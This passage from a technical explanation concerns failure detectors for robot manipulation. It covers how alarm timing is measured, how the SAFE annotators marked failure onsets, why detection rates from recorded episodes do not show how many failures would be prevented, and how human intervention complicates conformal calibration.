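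Average alarm times are of little use in such cases. There is plenty of time to help a robot that keeps missing a grasp until time runs out, but there may be none when a plate slips. The averages are also calculated differently, as Römer and colleagues leave out missed failures, while *SAFE* counts them as detected at the very end. A more useful measure is the share of failures for which the alarm comes early enough for the planned response. A team that calibrates on failures can account for this by using only the scores up to the last moment when an alarm would still be useful, so that a late alarm counts as a miss.

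People also judge the start of a failure differently from detectors, sometimes with good reason. The *SAFE* annotators marked the moment when they would have taken over, which was hard to pin down when the robot froze or kept retrying. Ma and colleagues found that some robots went wrong and then recovered. An alarm during such an episode counts as false under the conformal guarantee, although a person nearby might have wanted it.

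These alarm times come from recorded episodes, not from robots that acted on the alarms. Nobody intervened in the episodes annotated for *SAFE*, Lee and Har replayed stored data from their real arm, and Ma and colleagues leave intervention to future work. The detection rates therefore don't measure how many failures the alarms would prevent.

An intervention also affects the rest of the episode. If a person straightens the shirt for ten seconds and hands back control, a time-varying band will compare the second fold with calibration scores from a later stage. The team can stop the band's clock while the person helps, but the successful episodes used for calibration contained no interruptions. To keep the false-alarm limit after a restart, the team has to calibrate on episodes with the same kind of pause and help.
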